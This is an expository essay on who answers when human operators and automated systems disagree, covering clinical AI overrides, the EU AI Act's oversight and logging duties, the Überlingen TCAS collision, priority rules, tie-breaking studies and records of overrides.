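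A human decision-maker protects patients only while they can add something. If a program is right 99 per cent of the time and the doctor has no other information, most overrides will harm patients. The power to overrule is worth keeping for cases where the doctor knows more or the patient wants something different, and the doctor needs enough time to notice these cases.

### The deployer's share

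The hospital, not the clinician or the manufacturer, usually decides how much time there is. It also chooses the program's threshold or accepts the manufacturer's, which affects how often its staff have to override a recommendation.

One of the doctors whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed said that if a hospital's rules prescribe one action for every score above 6 and another for every score below it, they are "tying the hands of the cardiologist", who should then no longer have to answer for the result. This seems right. A hospital that wants its staff to apply a 5 per cent threshold to every patient has made the value judgement itself. It should defend that judgement when a patient bleeds, and can't reasonably blame staff for not using their own. If it leaves the judgement to clinicians, it should defend a competent override even when the patient turns out to have a clot.

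Staffing raises a similar problem. If a second reading takes two minutes per scan, a radiologist who reads 80 scans a day needs another 2 hours 40 minutes to read them all twice. Reading twice might protect the radiologist in court, but as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* notes, efficiency is one of the main attractions of AI in radiology. A hospital that allows time for only one reading keeps the savings and leaves the radiologist at greater risk of losing a lawsuit.

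A patient can try to hold the hospital liable in two ways. The hospital must pay for its employees' negligence, but in a genuine disagreement the employee was not negligent, so that claim should fail. The hospital also owes the patient a duty of its own. Lawton and colleagues mention claims for systemic negligence, such as poor training in how to use the technology. A patient could also argue that no competent hospital would have set that threshold or given one doctor so many scans. Such a claim could succeed even if the clinician's decision was sound, because the hospital had made the situation unnecessarily dangerous.

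If the hospital's choices were sound too, nobody was at fault. The hospital still has the best reason to pay, because it chose to use the program, benefits from it and can spread the cost over thousands of patients. But in most countries the law does not require it to.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make part of the deployer's share of responsibility a legal duty. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that help decide on jobs, education, asylum or public benefits.

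Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
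- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A hospital that gave its nurses an override button but forbade them to use it would have trouble meeting that requirement, and so might one that gave them no time to decide whether to use it.

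Neither article puts a duty on the nurse or doctor personally. (The Act uses "operator" for companies such as the provider and the deployer, not for the person using the system.) Article 14 requires that the clinician be able to override the system, but it doesn't cover who pays when an override goes wrong. A national court will still decide whether the override was negligent.

The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much, but not the tendency to reject good advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause this bias. Giving a tired radiologist fewer scans, for example, probably helps more than telling them about the bias.

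The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. If one of the two people disagrees with the system, that is enough to prevent action. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain identification, but it would not work for a lung clot, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

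None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, and a year later for systems built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July, postponed both dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices remain in the high-risk category, so hospitals will generally have until the later date.

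One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until the duties apply, a clinician who needs more time or authority to disagree with a program has to rely on national law and the hospital's policy.

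## Rules and records that make the next conflict easier to judge

A priority rule sets in advance who prevails when a person and a system conflict. A hospital might let nurses silence any pump alarm after checking the line, and an airline might require pilots to obey a collision warning even if an air traffic controller instructs otherwise. An investigator then doesn't have to compare two competent positions. An operator who knew the rule and broke it when no exception applied normally made an error, because a competent peer would have followed it. If the operator followed the rule and someone was harmed, the people who wrote the rule have to defend it.

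Aviation had no clear rule of this kind on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

### The collision over Überlingen

A Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people, many of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of the Swiss company Skyguide in Zurich. Both also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system meant as a last defence if a controller fails to keep aircraft apart. The two units coordinate so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these orders resolution advisories.

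BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes staffing and equipment problems in the Zurich control room. One controller was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The radar was in a reduced mode without its visual warning of converging aircraft, and the controller did not know this. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on another screen and another radio frequency.

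| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | Crew acknowledges and keeps descending | | Repeats the instruction |
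| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent | Misses the report because the Airbus is calling |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot objected again eight seconds before the collision.

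The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS orders should also have worked if both crews had obeyed them. This was a coordination breakdown, because neither the controller nor TCAS had information about the other's instructions.

Whether it was also operator error depends on what the Tupolev's crew had learned. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and a TCAS order to climb as a recommendation, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. International guidance was also inconsistent. ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to governments that its training guidance since 1997 had been to follow TCAS in such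 a conflict. But BFU notes that ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

An earlier incident suggests that competent peers might have done the same. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 kept descending, as the controller had ordered, although TCAS was ordering a climb. A DC-10 of the same airline was obeying its own TCAS order to descend. According to Fullbrook (2002), they passed within 10 metres of each other. Two experienced crews had made the same choice within 17 months, which suggests that the problem lay more in the guidance than in either crew.

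BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against its TCAS advisory. It also named as systemic causes the incomplete and contradictory rules on TCAS and Skyguide's failure to keep its workstations staffed at night.

### The rule that followed

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency strengthened its rules after reviewing the Japanese case, while the German investigation was still under way. Under the new procedure, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same rule for Britain.

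A descent like the Tupolev's would now break the rule and would normally count as operator error. If both crews followed the rule and still collided, investigators would have to examine TCAS and the rule itself instead of the pilots' choice.

Giving pilots so little discretion makes sense because at night they cannot judge another aircraft's height or path by eye, and each crew's safety depends on what the other does. If every crew follows TCAS 95 per cent of the time, both crews will follow it in only about 90 per cent of encounters (0.95 × 0.95).

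EUROCONTROL (2007) describes a case in which the rule worked. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb immediately while TCAS was instructing them to descend. They followed TCAS, as did the crew of the other aircraft, an Airbus A320, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

Crews do not always follow the rule, however. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* examines a near collision between an Airbus A319 and a business jet near Fribourg in June 2011, in which one crew followed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. *ACAS II*, a bulletin from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), warns that crews could read some flight manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft. A pilot who breaks the rule because the manual misstates it has a much better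 defence than one who ignores it.

Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported an advisory, but at Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the advisory and the controller never heard it. BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to the controller's screen automatically.

### The managers and the manufacturers

In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received 12-month suspended sentences. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports the judge's view that leaving one controller in charge at night violated the principles of air traffic safety. The managers had blamed the controllers. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* (2007) quotes the judge rejecting the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster.

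The fourth employee was fined 13,500 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007). (DW added 90 days in jail, and The Irish Times gave the fine as 150 francs. All three were probably describing the same penalty, since 90 daily units of 150 francs make 13,500.) The controller on duty never stood trial because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004.

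In *The Überlingen Case*, Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012) see the convictions as part of a shift away from blaming the individuals closest to an accident. The judges found no intent to harm, but held that the four people convicted could have corrected known safety problems and had not.

In 2006, a German civil court ordered Germany to compensate the Russian airline even though the controllers were Swiss, according to AviationPros' *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision* (2006). Relatives of the Tupolev's passengers sued the makers of TCAS in Barcelona. The first court found only one defect, a pilot's guide that did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller. On that basis, it awarded about $10.5 million for 30 deaths.

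An appeal court then accepted all three defects that the relatives had alleged. Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ended the case with *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015). Rodríguez Fernández's *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (2015) explains that the court rejected the claim of faulty software, because the makers had to build TCAS as the American aviation regulator had approved it. The court upheld the other two defects, the unclear guide and a missing reversal. TCAS can reverse its orders when one crew does the opposite of what it should, but it had not done so here. BFU had found that the programmed conditions for a reversal were not met, which would make the missing reversal a design failure and not a malfunction. The manufacturers were liable either way. The finding about the guide matters more for anyone drafting a priority rule, because it shows that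 an unclear statement of who prevails can make a product defective.

### Choosing who should prevail

The TCAS rule suits a conflict that lasts seconds and requires two crews to coordinate. Other work needs other rules.

| Who or what prevails | Where it works best | Main weakness | Who answers if following the rule does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Slower decisions where the person has extra information | People reject good advice | The operator if careless, otherwise whoever gave the operator the last word |
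| The system | Decisions within seconds, or coordination between several parties | The system's faults take effect unchecked | The manufacturer for a defect, and the authors of the rule |
| The safer action | Work that anyone can stop safely | It gives no answer when every option is dangerous | Whoever decided which action counts as safer |
| A third party | Decisions that can wait for another competent person | Delay and cost | The third party if careless, and the deployer for the staffing |

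Allegheny County combined two of these rules. Its call workers could override most scores but needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label.

A rule that the safer action prevails requires somebody to work out which action is safer. Wen and Faisal Khan address this for process plants in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (2024). They adapt the strategies that people use to resolve conflicts with each other, such as giving way or compromising, and choose between them according to the risk that remains after each one. Wen's earlier thesis calculates the risk of a conflict from its probability and its severity.

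A simplified, invented example shows how this differs from asking who is right. A controller has a high reading for the oil in a tank and wants to close the inlet valve. The operator thinks the level is low and wants to open it. Opening the valve when the level is high causes an overflow, with a harm of 100. Closing it when the level is low damages a pump, with a harm of 20. Stopping the plant costs 10 in either case. If the operator has a 70 per cent chance of being right, then

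expected harm from opening the valve = 0.30 × 100 = 30

expected harm from closing the valve = 0.70 × 20 = 14

expected harm from stopping the plant = 10

The operator is probably right, but opening the valve is the worst choice. Stopping is best when the operator has between a 50 and 90 per cent chance of being right.

The method requires a probability before anyone knows which reading is wrong, and in a new kind of failure that number may be a guess. Engineers also have to set the harm values in advance. If they rate the harm of an overflow at 20 instead of 100, opening the valve becomes the best choice, with an expected harm of 6. An operator who followed the result should not have to answer for the value the engineers set.

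### A tie-breaker who has not seen the argument

When there is time, a second person can settle a disagreement between a person and an AI. The first person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice.

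They tested both arrangements on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. Independent tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The person and the AI disagreed in about 33 per cent of cases. When people received correct advice that contradicted their own view, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time, but they were worse at stopping a wrong one.

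| When the person and the AI disagree | Correct decisions by the person advised | Correct decisions by the tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (21 of every 100 cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong (13 of every 100 cases) | 80% | 47% |

At those rates, the person advised would make about 17.5 correct decisions in the 34 disputed cases, and the tie-breaker about 21. The tie-breaker does better only if the AI is right in more than about 47 per cent of disagreements, and here it was right in 62 per cent. A hospital whose program falls below that threshold would do better to let its doctors make the final decision.

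Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of the arrangement. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the other two cover ties that the second person breaks correctly. If each doctor is right 85 per cent of the time and the program 95 per cent, the combined decisions are right 96.5 per cent of the time, which is better than either alone. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, the combined figure is 97.5 per cent, so the tie-breaking would make decisions less accurate than the program's own.

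The arrangement needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and nobody reviews a case in which the first person and the AI make the same mistake. The comparison paired up judgements from earlier studies, so it does not show how tie-breakers would behave in a busy clinic. The arrangement does help investigators, though, because it records what the first person thought before the AI could influence them.

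### What a conflict record should contain

BFU could reconstruct the last minute over Überlingen because the aircraft had recorded their movements, their TCAS orders and the voices in both cockpits. The copilot's objection is known only because a cockpit microphone recorded it. The control room had no such microphones, and BFU recommended installing them, along with equipment that could replay exactly what a controller's screen had shown.

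Most workplaces don't have cockpit recorders, but a short form can preserve the same kinds of evidence. The form below is filled in for an invented conflict over a drug pump.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System's position and time | 03:10:05, line blocked |
| Operator's position and time | 03:10:40, line not blocked; alarm silenced |
| What the system received | Line pressure 60 mmHg above the midnight reading |
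| What the operator saw | The alarm message, an open clamp, and the patient lying on the arm. The screen did not show the pressure. |
| Operator's stated reason | "Lying on arm, asleep. Will check again at 03:30." Entered at 03:12. |
| Software and settings | Version 4.2, alarm threshold 50 mmHg, clock correct |
| Priority rule in force | The nurse may silence a blockage alarm after checking the line |
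| Reviewer's category and confidence | Genuine disagreement 60%, operator error 20%, design failure 15%, malfunction 5% |
| What would change the finding | Evidence that the nurse did not check again at 03:30, or a replay that produces no alarm |

The patient's outcome is left out because it belongs in a separate file that the reviewer opens only after choosing a category. It also matters when the reason was entered, because a reason typed two minutes after the alarm is much better evidence than one typed after the patient has collapsed. Staff should be able to add to the record later, but not change the original entry.

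Recording confidence as a percentage lets the hospital check its reviewers. If a reviewer has put 60 per cent on the leading category in 50 records, later evidence should support about 30 of those findings. If it supports only 15, the reviewer is overconfident, and the hospital should be slow to discipline anyone based on that reviewer's findings.

### How records fail

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert does not guarantee a useful record. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 4.23 million alerts in 31 months. The software required a reason each time, but in 37.7 per cent of cases the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu, and in 43.4 per cent "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. About four out of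 five entries were therefore useless to an investigator.

The doctors were overriding about 4,500 alerts a day, and thinking about each one for ten seconds would have taken more than 12 hours of staff time daily, so it would be unfair to blame the overrides on laziness. Nearly 80 per cent of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by combining tablets of different strengths for one dose of warfarin.

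A hospital in that position should first remove the pointless alerts. It can then ask for a full record only when a conflict caused harm, could have caused serious harm, or came up in a random sample. The sample is there so that the records also include ordinary conflicts. Sampling one override in a thousand would have produced four or five records a day.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like those on human oversight, have been postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

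The logs will not amount to a conflict record. For systems that identify people remotely, the Act lists minimum contents, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, it requires logging events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not specifically mention the operator's reason for an override or what was on the screen. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The EU's new product liability rules generally give an injured person three years to sue, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the evidence that would have cleared its staff. It should keep the logs of any disputed case until the time for claims has passed.

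### Protecting staff who override

Staff will not write honest reasons if managers use the records against them. A priority rule gives some protection by itself. American aviation rules, for example, expressly allow a pilot to depart from a controller's clearance in response to a TCAS advisory, so the pilot does not have to justify disobeying the controller.

Where the person has the last word, protection has to come from employment law or the employer's own policy. The EU's Platform Work Directive is a good model. It requires companies such as delivery apps to give the staff who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and forbids dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating those staff for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it doesn't protect hospital nurses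 or benefits caseworkers.

Whistleblower laws are a poor way to protect people who override automated systems. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A nurse who silences an alarm is making a decision about a patient rather than reporting a danger, and would need a different kind of protection.

A deployer or a union can write that protection into a policy or a collective agreement. It should bar discipline for an override that the priority rule allowed and the operator recorded honestly, even if it turned out badly. The only exceptions should be those a just culture already makes, for gross negligence and wilful violations. The protection should also cover operators who follow the system, or staff will learn that overriding is safer for their careers. If a manager disciplines somebody soon after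 an override, the employer should have to show that it had another reason.
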